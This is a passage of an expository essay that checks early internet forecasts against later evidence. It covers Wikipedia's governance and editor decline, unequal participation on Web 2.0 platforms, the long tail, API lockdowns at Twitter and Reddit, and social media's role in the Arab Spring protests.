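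English Wikipedia has since become more oligarchic, as Michels's theory predicts, and then partly reversed the change. Its editors appointed 408 administrators in 2007 and seven in 2021, after the public questioning of candidates had become notoriously unpleasant. In 2024 they tried electing administrators by secret ballot and adopted a recall procedure that lets 25 experienced editors force an administrator to seek approval again.

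Croatian Wikipedia is the clearest case of leaders imposing their own interests. In *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025), the communication scholar Benjamin Mako Hill, who coauthored the oligarchy study, describes how far-right nationalists took all the administrative posts and banned people who disagreed. Removing them took ten years. Smaller editions are probably more vulnerable, since a few determined people can outnumber everyone else.

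Editors have done better against the Wikimedia Foundation, which owns the servers. In 2019 the foundation banned an English Wikipedia administrator for a year without showing the community its evidence. More than twenty administrators resigned in protest, and the foundation let the editors' elected Arbitration Committee review the ban, which the committee lifted. In June 2025 the foundation began a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles and paused it within days because editors objected. Facebook's users and ICANN's voters never had this leverage, since neither organization depended as much on their unpaid work. The forecast that contributors would hold power has come true only for a fairly small number of experienced editors, and readers have no formal say.

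### How the door closed

The number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues asked whether newcomers had become worse or were being treated worse.

The researchers drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters judged the newcomers' first edits without knowing the dates, and sorted the newcomers into vandals, jokers, well-meaning but unproductive people, and valuable contributors. The share in the last two groups fell from 92 percent in early 2005 to 80 percent in early 2006. It then hardly changed, so it was steady when the number of active editors began to decline.

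The treatment of well-meaning newcomers changed. In early 2006, 6.1 percent of them had an edit undone from their first session (a run of edits less than an hour apart). A year later, the figure was 18.2 percent. Over the same year, the share still editing two months or more after their first session fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent and did not recover.

Wikipedia's volunteers had reasons for being stricter. In 2005 an article had falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, and in 2006 Wales urged contributors to put quality ahead of quantity. Volunteers also had new software for rejecting edits. By 2012 one program, ClueBot NG, was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Another, Huggle, showed volunteers suspicious edits one at a time, to accept or reject with a click. The share of rejections of well-meaning newcomers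 that were made with software rose from zero in 2006 to 40 percent in 2010. When rejected newcomers tried to discuss the decision, people who had undone the edit by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010, while Huggle users replied 7 percent of the time on average.

The rules also became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005. By 2011 there were only 16 proposals, and experienced editors were more likely than new ones to get their changes to existing rules accepted.

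Well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone had about 40 percent lower odds of staying, other things being equal. The additional effect of a software-assisted rejection appears much larger, but the estimate is very imprecise. Newcomers also became less likely to stay each year for reasons the model does not capture, so rejection explains only part of the decline.

Rival explanations for Wikipedia's loss of editors are that the encyclopedia was nearly finished, or that people had moved to Facebook. Community Data Science's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) reports a replication on 769 Wikia wikis, which grew, leveled off and shrank in much the same way. They did so at different dates, which counts against Facebook as the cause. Newcomers there also met more rejection as the wikis aged. The wikis had too few bots to test the effect of software, so automated tools may have worsened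 Wikipedia's decline without being its root cause. The study acknowledges that nobody has a satisfying account of why communities go through this cycle.

It is hard to restrict who can edit a wiki without losing good contributions. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) examined 136 wikis that suddenly required people to log in before editing. Vandalism fell, but most of the contributions that disappeared were good ones. Hill told Joseph of a fan site whose manager was proud of blocking over 70 percent of bad edits and had not noticed that good ones had dropped by 20 to 40 percent. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) tested a friendlier approach, a page of easy first tasks, in a controlled experiment on 27 Wikipedias and found modest gains.

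Goldman was therefore wrong that Wikipedia would fail by 2010 but largely right about the pressure on it. Editors avoided being overrun, but the site became somewhat less open. Articles about the 2012 study still sometimes present Wikipedia as dying, a habit criticized in *From the Annals of Bad Wikipedia Commentary* on the blog The Wikipedian. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia stopped declining around 2014 and has since been roughly 30,000 to 40,000. They maintain several times as many articles as editors did in 2007.

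### Answers without visits

Losing readers is now the bigger worry for Wikipedia, since its future editors and donors come from among them. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen about 8 percent in a year. One cause is Google's AI Overviews, which answer a question above the search results. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that they cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent, though Google disputes the measure. Hill says AI companies are "kicking the legs out from underneath the table they're eating off of". Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia Norway, makes nearly the same comparison in Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026).

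The foundation can't charge for the articles, which the license makes free to everyone, including AI companies, so it charges for fast, reliable delivery. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that Google and Meta are among the companies paying and that the foundation is slowing down certain scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. These payments make Wikipedia a little more dependent on large companies, although donations still cover most of the budget.

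Political attacks have also grown. Elon Musk and others on the American right accuse Wikipedia of bias and antisemitism and have questioned the foundation's nonprofit status. In October 2025 Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model, with many articles copied from Wikipedia, as the license allows. Barlow conceded that governments would still rule people's bodies, and some governments have imprisoned Wikipedia volunteers. The foundation is enlarging the team that tries to protect them.

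AI also changes the economics that Benkler described. Small tasks mattered because each volunteer had little time, but one person with a language model can now produce whole articles quickly. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) studied WikiVault, an AI tool that volunteers adopted on Korean Wikipedia, and suggests that a much smaller group might now write what once took many people. It also warns that a larger encyclopedia gives the community more to govern, and that it isn't clear where experienced editors will come from if most people contribute through such tools. Checking articles now takes more effort than writing them. In August 2025 English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete obviously machine-written articles without the usual week of discussion.

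### Why there is only one Wikipedia

Benkler's conditions explain some of the failures. In 2007 the publisher Penguin invited the public to write a novel on a wiki, and about 1,500 people registered. The plot became incoherent, as he would have expected. Wikibooks, Wikipedia's sister project for textbooks, has stayed small, probably because each chapter depends on the ones before it, unlike an encyclopedia article. Maps divide easily into streets and buildings, and OpenStreetMap, which volunteers have drawn since 2004, is the nearest thing to a second Wikipedia.

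The conditions don't explain why most projects that meet them also fail. Hill finds that most peer-production sites never attract many contributors. Several groups tried to write online encyclopedias before or alongside Wikipedia, with much the same raw material. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's own newspaper, recounts an early explanation that projects like Wikipedia grew because their institutions were deeply open. But openness can't be enough, since by Hill's account the sites that never attracted contributors were very open too. Being first to become large probably matters a lot, because readers and editors go where the others are. Sanger found this out when he launched Citizendium, a rival with real names and expert supervision, in 2006 and it never came close to Wikipedia's size.

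Integration was also a harder condition to meet than it looked in 2002, because it takes more work as a project succeeds. A wiki at the top of Google's results has to fend off marketers every day, a problem that obscure wikis mostly avoid. Kuro5hin, one of the projects Benkler described, was a site where members voted on one another's essays. It went offline in 2016. Another, the Open Directory, where some 40,000 volunteers had sorted the web by subject, closed in 2017. AOL owned it and had little reason to keep paying for it. Benkler's 2001 draft also cited Google, which ranked pages by counting other people's links, and Amazon, which published its customers' reviews. Both companies could pay for integration out of their profits, and both flourished.

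In 2006 the writer Nicholas Carr suggested a simpler explanation, that people worked for nothing online only because a market for their work had not formed yet. He and Benkler bet on whether, in about five years, the most influential sites would depend mainly on volunteers or on people working for money. In 2012 both claimed to have won, Carr because companies ran the big sites and Benkler because unpaid users filled them. Benkler has the better case on the wording of the bet, since few people who posted on Facebook expected to earn anything. But his draft had distinguished commons-based production from a proprietary kind, such as Eureka, a private database where Xerox's repair technicians shared their fixes. Most of the sites that supported his case were proprietary too, which made them closer to Eureka than to Wikipedia.

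## Web 2.0: the promise that everyone would have a voice

When Carr and Benkler made their bet in 2006, the technology industry already called company-owned sites filled by unpaid users "Web 2.0." Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer manuals, held the first Web 2.0 conference in October 2004. His company and a conference organizer had come up with the name while brainstorming about what the companies that survived the dot-com crash had in common.

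### Two meanings of participation

O'Reilly's *What Is Web 2.0* (2005) defines the term mostly by pairing old things with new ones: Britannica Online with Wikipedia, personal websites with blogs, "publishing" with "participation". A Web 2.0 service runs on the web instead of being sold as packaged software, its owner updates it constantly, and it improves as more people use it, because their use adds to its data.

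O'Reilly borrowed from the journalist Dan Gillmor the idea that "the former audience" would decide what was important, instead of a few people in a back room. But he also wrote that only a small percentage of users would contribute on purpose, so he advised companies to collect value as a side effect of ordinary use. Napster, a music-sharing program, had done this by automatically offering each song a user downloaded to everyone else. A service that works this way can have a hundred million participants even if very few of them express anything.

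Promoters made four claims in these years that someone can check:

- Audiences become authors (adoption). Ordinary people would write, film and comment in public.
- Gatekeepers lose power (power). Editors and broadcasters would no longer decide what the public sees. Greenwell (2019) traces this hope to Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, who wrote in 1995 that the media empires were dissolving "into an array of cottage industries".
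- Niche works gain share (outcome). Obscure books, songs and films would together outsell the hits.
- Government opens up (institution). Officials would publish their data and let citizens take part in decisions.

### Who posts

In *The digital production gap* (2011), the sociologist Jen Schradie used surveys of American adults to study who took part in ten online activities, from running a website to posting in discussion forums. Even among people already online, those with more income and education were more likely to take part. Her follow-up, summarized in CITRIS's *Democracy and Digital Inequality*, drew on 13 national surveys from 2002 to 2008 and found that the education gap in blogging had not narrowed. Optimists had expected the production gap to close as the internet spread.

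*The AI Gap and Digital Production Inequality* reports that Black Americans were less likely than white Americans to be online, but that those who were online were more likely to blog. *The gendered digital production gap* (2015) compared six activities and found that men produced more than women in five of them.

Smartphones seem to have removed part of the class gap. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (2024) surveyed 2,745 adult users, examined the accounts of 869 who agreed to it, and found no significant difference by education in who had ever posted a video. About 52 percent of users had, and a third of American adults used TikTok, so about one adult in six had posted a video there. Hardly anyone could have done that in 2004. The adoption forecast held if becoming an author means having published something at least once.

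It looks much weaker if the test is who makes what other people see. The most active quarter of these users produced 98 percent of the public videos, another 15 percent produced the rest, and 60 percent had no public videos. The typical person who had posted had six public videos and 149 likes in total. Pew's earlier studies found much the same on Twitter, where the most active tenth of American adult users wrote 80 percent of that group's tweets in 2019 and the most active quarter wrote 97 percent in 2021.

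Participation is lopsided even when the task is small and useful. On X (Twitter until 2023), volunteers write Community Notes that correct misleading posts. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), 1 percent of contributors wrote 28 percent of the notes and 10 percent wrote 58 percent, although the work had become less concentrated since the early days. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) attributes the inequality in comments on news articles mainly to a few people who comment constantly, rather than to the many who comment slightly less than average.

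These active users are also more partisan than everyone else. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used two large election surveys to compare how often Americans post about politics with how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other. On both Facebook and Twitter, people with the widest gap in warmth posted most. Political posting fell between 2020 and 2024, but this pattern persisted and became steeper on Twitter. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* found that only 14 percent of X users say they post at least some political content there. Political posts are therefore an unreliable guide to what the public thinks, because they overrepresent its most partisan members.

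The claim that audiences would become authors was therefore partly right, but O'Reilly's remark that only a small percentage of users would deliberately contribute was a better forecast.

### Who gets read

In *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Hindman wrote that it may be "easy to speak in cyberspace, but it remains difficult to be heard." He found that links between political websites were concentrated on a handful of sites in each subject. Since search engines rank pages largely by links, those sites also drew the search traffic. Most of the best-read political bloggers he profiled had attended elite universities, so the new gatekeepers had much the same background as the old ones.

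The pattern has lasted. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) examined X, YouTube and Gab, which has much looser moderation. For each five-day window, they took the median response to each user's posts and measured how unequal the users were. One measure, the average divided by the standard deviation, is close to zero when a few enormous values dominate. For the attention that users received, it stayed near zero almost everywhere. The number of posts people wrote was sometimes spread more evenly, perhaps because people have limited time to post but there is no such limit on the likes they can receive.

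Inequality stayed fairly stable over time on each of the three platforms, and Pecile and colleagues suggest that better design alone may not change it. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because all three platforms have likes and public follower counts, which help popular accounts become more popular, and the study includes no service built around small groups.

The concentration is even greater when sites are grouped by owner. *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a browser extension that recorded the desktop browsing of 4,608 volunteers between June 2024 and December 2025. They visited 344,753 sites but spent about half their time on the top ten. Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, accounted for 35 percent of all their browsing time, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for 8.9 percent. According to PPC Land, an advertising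 trade publication, news sites got 2.5 percent, slightly less than AI chatbots.

People hear more voices than these figures suggest. Email, mostly Gmail, made up a quarter of the time, and an email service is not a publisher. YouTube also carries millions of speakers under one owner. Still, YouTube and Facebook alone took about a quarter of the time not spent on email. The study also omits phones, where TikTok is far bigger, and work computers.

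Traditional gatekeepers did lose power. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that, across 48 countries and territories, 54 percent of people now get news from social media and video networks, 52 percent from television and 51 percent from news organizations' own sites and apps. This was the first year that social media and video networks led. About 27 percent get some news from individual creators each week, but only 3 percent rely on creators alone, and people who follow creators consume more traditional news than average.

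The forecast that gatekeepers would lose power was right about editors, but much of their power over what people see went to the platforms, which became gatekeepers themselves. A platform's decision can now raise or lower a newspaper's reach. Meta said in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook, and the Reuters Institute thinks this probably helps explain why more people reported getting news there.

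### The long tail

Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, made the most testable of these forecasts in *The Long Tail* (2004). A record shop had to sell about two copies of a CD a year to justify the shelf space, while an online store could list a song for almost nothing. On a chart of songs ranked by sales, the hits form a tall head on the left and everything else forms a long, low tail. Anderson argued that the tail was huge, since listeners on Rhapsody, an early streaming service, played every one of the 400,000 most popular tracks at least once a month. He predicted that enough non-hits together would make a bigger market than the hits.

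Chris Anderson wrote that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside the 130,000 titles that an average large bookstore carried. He corrected the share to about a quarter in his 2006 book.

Anita Elberse, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, tested the theory on some of the same services. In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008), she reported that 1 percent of Rhapsody's tracks received 32 percent of the plays. At Quickflix, an Australian service that rented DVDs by post, the top tenth of titles made up nearly half of all rentals. She concluded that hits were as dominant as ever. Anderson replied within days, in *Excellent HBR piece challenging the Long Tail* (2008), that her analysis looked "rock solid" but that they defined head and tail differently, which led to very different results. He defined the head as whatever the largest physical shop would stock,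 about 10,000 tracks at Wal-Mart and 3,000 DVDs at Blockbuster.

| Service (2006) | Top 1% of titles | Top 10% of titles | Titles a large shop would stock | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhapsody | 32% | 78% | 32% | 68% |
| Quickflix | 18% | 48% | 70% | 30% |

Both descriptions fit the same data because one defines hits as a percentage of the catalog and the other as a fixed number of titles. As a catalog grows, the top 10,000 titles can lose share while the top 1 percent, which now contains more titles, gains it. Anderson's definition makes sense for a shopkeeper deciding whether an online store has something extra to sell.

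For a musician hoping for an audience, the relevant figure is plays per track. Elberse's Rhapsody sample had about 32 million plays in three months. By Anderson's definition, the 10,000 or so head tracks averaged about 980 plays each, and the million tail tracks averaged about 21. The tail had more plays in total only because it had about 100 times as many tracks.

Elberse also found that between 2000 and 2005 the number of home videos selling only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, but the number selling none quadrupled. Over the same period, the number of titles that made up the top tenth of weekly sales fell by more than half. She found no separate audience for obscure films. Quickflix customers who rented the least popular titles rented the most DVDs overall, and still took about a third of them from the most popular tenth.

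Later streaming figures support the same conclusion. Luminate, which tracks music sales, counted 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023. About 86 percent had 1,000 plays or fewer that year, and 45.6 million had none. Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months. Anderson was right that niche works would find more buyers in total, but most of their makers still had few listeners, and the companies that run the catalogs collect the total from all those small sales.

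### Open government

In December 2007 O'Reilly hosted about thirty campaigners who drew up eight principles for publishing government data. The United States opened a public catalog, Data.gov, in May 2009, and it now lists hundreds of thousands of datasets. But a new administration can withdraw what an earlier one published. In early 2025 American agencies removed thousands of web pages and datasets, and a judge ordered the health agencies to restore some of theirs.

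The forecast about institutions held in part, much more for data than for decisions. In 2011 the White House opened a petition site, We the People, and promised to answer any petition that collected 5,000 signatures in thirty days. It raised the threshold to 25,000 within weeks and to 100,000 in 2013. One petition, about unlocking mobile phones, led to a law in 2014. The site disappeared when the presidency changed hands in January 2021. Like Facebook with its votes, the White House set the threshold and could end the scheme at any time.

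### How open participation produced concentrated ownership

O'Reilly wrote that "network effects from user contributions are the key to market dominance", which was one of his best predictions. A service with a network effect becomes more useful to each user as others join. Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later* (2026) quotes David Lazer, who led the browsing study: "You get bigger by being big." Someone with forty-five friends on one network and five on a better one will probably join the bigger network, which makes it more attractive to the next person.

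Hindman added a second mechanism that works even for sites without friends or followers. For *The Internet Trap* (2018), he studied the daily traffic of the top 300 websites from July 2005 to June 2008. He argued that small advantages in keeping visitors compound like interest. In a hypothetical example, if two sites start with equal audiences and one audience grows by 0.2 percent more each day, it will be about twice as large as the other after a year and 38 times as large after five. A faster page or a better recommendation can provide that edge, and a rich company can afford more engineers to find one, so keeping an audience is expensive even though opening a website costs almost nothing.

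Advertising reinforced both mechanisms. A free service can grow quickly, and the more people use it, the more data it has for choosing what to show them. O'Reilly mocked DoubleClick, an advertising company, for believing that size mattered and that a few top websites would dominate, and he praised Google for placing small advertisements on millions of small sites. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008. Small sites earned money from those advertisements, but Google ran the market for them. PPC Land reports that Alphabet took in more than $87 billion from advertising in the first three months of 2026, and that Amazon, Google and Meta received 58.8 percent of American advertising spending in 2025.

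Users can still leave a platform. Facebook overtook MySpace in the United States in 2009, and TikTok grew huge long after Facebook did. But Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) reports that the three platforms most Americans use, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, are among the oldest. TikTok also grew with money from ByteDance, which was already a large company.

### Twitter and Reddit in 2023

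The remaining mechanism is control of the API (application programming interface), the set of commands through which an outside program can fetch data from a service or act on it. In a clear forecast that failed, O'Reilly wrote that opportunities for lock-in were "not to be found via control over software APIs", and that a company that tried to create lock-in this way would be working against the strengths of the web.

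Twitter at first let anyone build on its API. Most of its early phone apps came from outside developers, and one of them, Twitterrific, helped popularize the word "tweet". Outside apps brought in users but did not usually show Twitter's advertisements. In 2012 Twitter capped most new outside apps at 100,000 users. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, when it badly needed money. On January 12, 2023, Twitterrific, Tweetbot and other apps stopped working without warning, and a week later Twitter added a rule against building substitutes for its own app. In March it replaced free access with paid plans. The cheapest let a developer read 10,000 tweets a month for $100, and businesses reportedly had to pay $42,000 a month or more.

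Academics lost their free access too, which made questions like those in this section harder to answer. The newest Twitter data in the study by Pecile and colleagues is from February 2023, the month Twitter announced the end of free access.

Reddit, a collection of discussion boards run by volunteer moderators, followed in April. It set a price of $12,000 for 50 million requests. Christian Selig, who had written a popular Reddit phone app called Apollo, said that his users had made 7 billion requests in the previous month. At that rate he would have owed about $20 million a year. On June 12 moderators of more than 8,000 boards closed them for two days in protest. Reddit told moderators who held out longer that it could replace them, and nearly all the boards reopened. Apollo shut down on June 30.

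Reddit had a reasonable complaint, since it was losing money and AI companies were training their models on its users' conversations without paying. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he saw no need to give that value to some of the world's largest companies for free. In early 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to the posts, but the people who had written them got none of the money. The moderators' strike failed where similar protests by Wikipedia's editors had succeeded, partly because Reddit's volunteers had no practical way to move their boards elsewhere.

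O'Reilly's own essay explains his mistake. He had allowed an exception for a vendor that could "control both ends of every interaction", and Twitter could, because writers and readers both had to use its servers. Gmail takes more desktop time than any other site, but Google cannot lock in its users as easily because they can write to people on Yahoo or Outlook. O'Reilly also warned that companies might tighten control of their data once they saw it as their main advantage, as Reddit did.

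### Who did get a hearing

Some people whom no editor would have hired found large audiences. Eliot Higgins was an unemployed office worker in Leicester when he began blogging in 2012 about weapons shown in videos from Syria. He taught himself to identify the weapons, founded the investigative group Bellingcat in 2014, and helped trace the missile launcher that shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine.

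The history of #MeToo is more mixed. Tarana Burke, an activist, began using the phrase on MySpace in 2006 to help survivors of sexual violence, and few people outside her field noticed. In October 2017, after newspaper investigations of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, the actress Alyssa Milano invited women to reply with it, and within a day Facebook had counted 12 million posts and reactions. The platforms let millions of women speak at once, which no newspaper could have done, but the women needed a celebrity and professional reporters to be heard.

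Creators can also earn a living without a publisher's approval. YouTube said in 2025 that it had paid more than $100 billion over four years to creators, musicians and media companies, and it gives makers of longer videos 55 percent of the advertising revenue. This is probably the best evidence for the optimists. The money is concentrated, though. On Twitch, a live video site, the top 1 percent of paid streamers received more than half of the payouts, according to data that hackers took in 2021.

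Schradie has since become more pessimistic. Schradie and Bekirsky (2020) argue in *The Digital Production Gap in the Algorithmic Era* that platforms' control of distribution makes it even harder for ordinary people to be heard than it was on the early web. Writers who publish by email newsletter have a partial defense, because they can take their list of subscribers to another company, whereas a YouTuber who leaves has to build a new audience.

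### Networks that let people leave

Some newer networks try to give everyone that freedom. Mastodon, which began in 2016, consists of thousands of independently run servers that exchange messages, as email servers do. A user who dislikes one server can move to another and keep the same followers, though not the old posts. Bluesky, which grew out of a project that Twitter funded, publishes its protocol so that others can run parts of the network. It had about 40 million accounts by the end of October 2025, nearly all still on the company's own servers.

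Neither has displaced the large platforms. Törnberg found that the share of Americans using networks outside the main seven did not grow significantly between 2020 and 2024, although his last survey covered only part of the rush to Bluesky after the 2024 election. Meta's Threads, which let people sign up with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people, passed 400 million monthly users in August 2025. Threads users can choose to exchange some posts with Mastodon, for as long as Meta allows it.

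The European Union has tried to do the same by law. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to let smaller ones connect to them. WhatsApp opened to its first two outside apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, in Europe in November 2025, and its users have to opt in to exchange messages with people on either. The requirement does not cover social networks. The Act required the European Commission to consider by May 2026 whether to extend it to them, which would take new legislation. Without such legislation, people who leave Instagram for an unconnected rival cannot take their followers with them.

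## Social media and the fall of governments

Facebook's size helped protest organizers because many of the people they hoped to reach already had accounts. Around 2010, many commentators expected this to help crowds bring down dictators.

### The forecast and its critics

*Liberation Technology* (Diamond, 2010) gave the best-known name to the hope that digital technology would help bring down authoritarian governments. Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, used the term for any information technology that can expand freedom, chiefly the internet, mobile phones and sites such as Facebook. In January 2001, text messages had helped bring more than a million people onto the streets of Manila, and President Joseph Estrada lost power within days. Diamond wrote that citizens who used such tools well "can bring authoritarianism down". Iran's government had crushed huge protests in 2009,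 but he thought the internet had given Iranians the knowledge and capacity that "will eventually bring down autocracy" there. He expected the outcome to depend on political organization and strategy as well as technology.

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer, had worked on Western-funded internet projects in the former Soviet Union and quit because they sometimes seemed to hurt the causes they promoted. In *How dictators watch us on the web* (2009), he forecast that rulers would use the web for surveillance, propaganda and distraction. In Minsk in 2006, young people had used a blogging site to arrange gatherings where they did little more than eat ice cream. The police read the announcements, often arrived first, and identified participants from their own photographs.

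Morozov's main target was Clay Shirky of New York University, whose 2008 book *Here Comes Everybody* explained how easily groups could now organize. In *The net advantage*, Shirky admitted to "undue" optimism and made a narrower forecast. He argued that a government that shut down its phone networks would damage itself, because a modern economy cannot work without them, and that in some countries this would give protesters a net advantage. In *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011), he added that people should look for change over years and decades, as citizens became used to discussing public affairs with one another.

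The journalist Malcolm Gladwell doubted that online ties were strong enough for dangerous activism. The Wilson Quarterly's *Tweeting Toward Freedom* (2011) summarizes his example of the four black students who began the 1960 sit-in at a segregated lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. They were two pairs of roommates from one dormitory, and three had gone to high school together. Gladwell also thought successful movements needed hierarchy and discipline, which Facebook did not provide. Shirky replied that committed people could still use social media well.

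The optimists' forecast combines three claims:

- Faster mobilization (capability). People can assemble a large protest quickly, even where the state controls the press.
- Lasting gains (institution and outcome). Countries will be freer afterwards.
- Rulers unable to cope (power). Governments will fail to control the tools, or will harm themselves by trying.

### How thirty thousand people turned up

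Most people will join a dangerous protest only if enough others have already joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much depends on the first few. Suppose that in a square of a hundred people, one will riot alone, another will riot if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on, until all hundred are rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person riots, although the two crowds hold almost the same opinions.

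Shirky used a version of the information cascade, an idea the political scientist Susanne Lohmann had applied to the East German protests of 1989. If a small protest goes unpunished, onlookers learn that protesting is fairly safe and that others share their views, so more of them come to the next one. Phones and social networks can show this to far more people, but they can also scare people off by showing protesters being beaten. Morozov joked that most fence-sitters in Belarus had gone "searching for higher fences".

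In Egypt, protests before 2011 rarely drew more than a thousand people. After police beat a young man, Khaled Said, to death in 2010, a Facebook page in his memory gained hundreds of thousands of followers. Its administrators, including Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing manager, worked with several youth movements to call a protest for January 25, 2011. They published starting points in Cairo and six other cities, a start time and a list of slogans. About 30,000 people came out that day. Marchers used Twitter to report where the police were, and the Cairo marches converged on Tahrir Square, although the organizers had not planned this. By February 11 well over a million people were in the streets, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned.

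*Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (Tufekci and Wilson, 2012) reports a survey of 1,050 of the Tahrir protesters, conducted less than two weeks later. Two thirds had never been to a protest before. Of those surveyed, 48 percent said they first heard of the demonstrations face to face, 28 percent through Facebook, 13 percent by phone and 4 percent from satellite television. Those who used Facebook to communicate about the protests had about 1.4 times the odds of having been there on the first day, other things being equal. This would raise the sample's average chance of being there that day from 36 percent to about 44 percent.

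The figure for the telephone was slightly higher, at 1.5, so older technology seems to have mattered as much. Tufekci and Wilson used a loose standard of statistical significance, and they found most respondents through other respondents because the streets were still dangerous. Since everyone in the sample had protested, the survey provides some evidence about who came early but not about who would have stayed home without Facebook.

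Tunisians used social media mainly to get around a news blackout. On December 17, 2010, a fruit seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials harassed him. Protests followed, and bloggers passed phone videos of them to Al Jazeera, which broadcast the videos to Tunisians who had no internet. The national trade union federation also organized strikes across the country. On January 13, 2011, President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali promised to end internet censorship, and the next day he fled.

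The best evidence that a social network can cause protests comes from Russia. VK, the country's largest social network, spread first among students at its founder's university, so their home towns got it early, largely by chance. The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova used this early spread to study how VK affected the 2011 protests against election fraud. They found that a city with 10 percent more VK users was 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest, and that protests there were about 19 percent larger. Support for the government was also higher in cities with more users, and Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

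The claim that social media helps mobilize protesters was right when people already wanted to protest. Morozov gave the example of a group that drew enormous crowds against Colombia's FARC guerrillas in 2008. The next year it used the same methods to organize a worldwide protest against Hugo Chávez, hoping for 50 million people, but only a few thousand came.

### What became of the Arab Spring

The uprisings spread from Tunisia and Egypt to much of the Arab world. In *Digital technologies and the new public square*, Rocha Menocal (2018) argues that the uprisings prompted reforms in Morocco and Jordan, whose kings wanted to avoid Mubarak's fate, but mostly did not bring the democracy people had sought.

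| Country | 2011 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Ben Ali fled | Free elections and a new constitution in 2014; President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and has since jailed many opponents |
| Egypt | Mubarak resigned | A free presidential election in 2012; the army took power in 2013, and its commander became president |
| Libya | Rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi | Civil wars and rival governments |
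| Yemen | President Ali Abdullah Saleh agreed to go | Civil war from 2014 |
| Bahrain | The monarchy crushed the protests with Saudi help | The monarchy has jailed or exiled most opposition leaders |
| Syria | The government fired on protesters | Civil war, until armed rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 |

Ghonim said in 2011, "If you want to liberate [a people], give them the Internet." Within five years he was telling audiences he had been wrong. Egypt's young activists had filled Tahrir Square, but in March 2011 one of their leaders, Amr Hamzawy, admitted they were still looking for a good name for a party. The 2012 presidential run-off was between the Muslim Brotherhood's candidate and Mubarak's last prime minister, both of whom had the backing of an organization.

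Tunisia's democracy lasted longest, probably in part because its trade union federation helped broker a settlement between Islamists and secular parties in 2013. This supports Gladwell's view that movements need organizations, though the federation did not stop Saied from seizing power.

The Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth has found a similar pattern worldwide in a count of campaigns since 1900 to overthrow a government or win independence. About 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent did in the 2010s, when 8 percent of violent ones succeeded. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign also fell, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Chenoweth thinks that campaigns now rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, that rulers have learned to respond, and that online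 organizing makes crowds easy to gather but also easy to watch. The falling success rate does not necessarily mean fewer victories, because easier organizing may also start weak campaigns that would never have begun before.

Zeynep Tufekci, who led the Tahrir survey, became much less optimistic as she watched later protests. She argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* that organizing a large protest used to build the organizers' skills. The planners of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and loudspeakers, and in doing so learned to make decisions together. Politicians who saw the crowd could tell that its organizers were capable of much more. Organizers can now gather a crowd of the same size in days without acquiring that ability. When the Turkish government offered to negotiate with the people occupying Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, the occupiers had no leaders with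 the authority to accept a deal, and the police soon cleared the park. Tufekci says such movements get stuck repeating the tactic that first worked.

Malaysia, which held elections and changed more slowly, fits the optimists' predictions better. In 2010 Diamond judged that the country was possibly closer to a democratic breakthrough than at any time in four decades. He credited the online newspaper Malaysiakini with widening public debate, though he expected political factors to matter more. In 2018 the ruling coalition lost power for the first time since independence.

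Shirky's forecast of "a net improvement for democracy" looks wrong worldwide so far. In 2024, V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, counted more autocracies than democracies for the first time in about two decades. Social media may have had little to do with that, but the claim of lasting gains has proved wrong in most of the countries that inspired it.

### What Chinese censors delete

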